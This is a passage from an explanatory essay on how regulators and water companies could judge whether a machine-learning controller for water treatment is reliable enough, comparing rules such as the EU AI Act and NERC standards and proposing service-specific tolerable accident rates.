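The company could instead start from the harm it will tolerate. If it accepts unsafe water reaching customers once in 1,000 years, and the sensor and valve fail to stop a dangerous dose 1 time in 1,000, the model may choose such a dose about once a year, or once in 105,000 decisions. By the rule of three, the company would need about 315,000 decisions without a dangerous dose, which means running the model beside the existing controller for three years without acting on its choices. Even that would be too little, because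 readings five minutes apart are nearly identical and are not independent trials. The company would also need to test the model on simulated floods and broken sensors.

### Who decides what is reliable enough

| Rules | Main demands | Failure rate for the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 guidance | Testing, human oversight, fallback | None |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, accuracy, oversight, records | None; the provider declares an accuracy |
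| NERC standards | Regular grid assessments, monitored alarms | None |
| US nuclear rules | Licensed operators, approval of risky changes | None specific to AI |
| British nuclear principles | Good development and independent checks | A limit on what companies may claim for the whole system |
| TR 5469 | Methods for separating, checking and backing up AI | None |

There are good reasons for this flexibility. A wrong chlorine dose can do far more harm than a wrong forecast of tomorrow's demand, so a single permitted failure rate for "AI in infrastructure" would be too strict for the forecast or too loose for the dose. Regulators also cannot verify a very low failure rate by testing, and a company forced to state one might produce a figure with little evidence for it. Rules about fallback still protect people if the model turns out to be less reliable than estimated.

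Water companies must also meet numerical limits on water quality. European law, for instance, allows no *E. coli* in a 100-millilitre sample of tap water. A regulator can enforce that limit without knowing anything about the software. But laboratory results for *E. coli* usually take about a day, and people may have drunk the water by then. A good record in ordinary weather is also weak evidence of how the model will behave in a flood.

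Under flexible rules, a company can follow every step and still deploy a model that fails too often. The AI Act initially lets the provider of an infrastructure system decide what accuracy is "appropriate" and whether its own product achieves it. Harmonised standards may eventually narrow that choice. Until then, two water companies could declare very different error rates for the same job, and an inspector would have no agreed figure for rejecting either.

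Regulators could set a tolerable accident rate for each service, as aviation regulators did, rather than one number for all AI. They could then require the company to show how the model, the backup and the operators together would meet that rate. The company would have to say how often it expects the model to make a dangerous mistake, what evidence supports that figure, and how much it relies on the backup. If it could not support a low rate for the model, it could still get approval by narrowing the model's range or adding a better independent safeguard.
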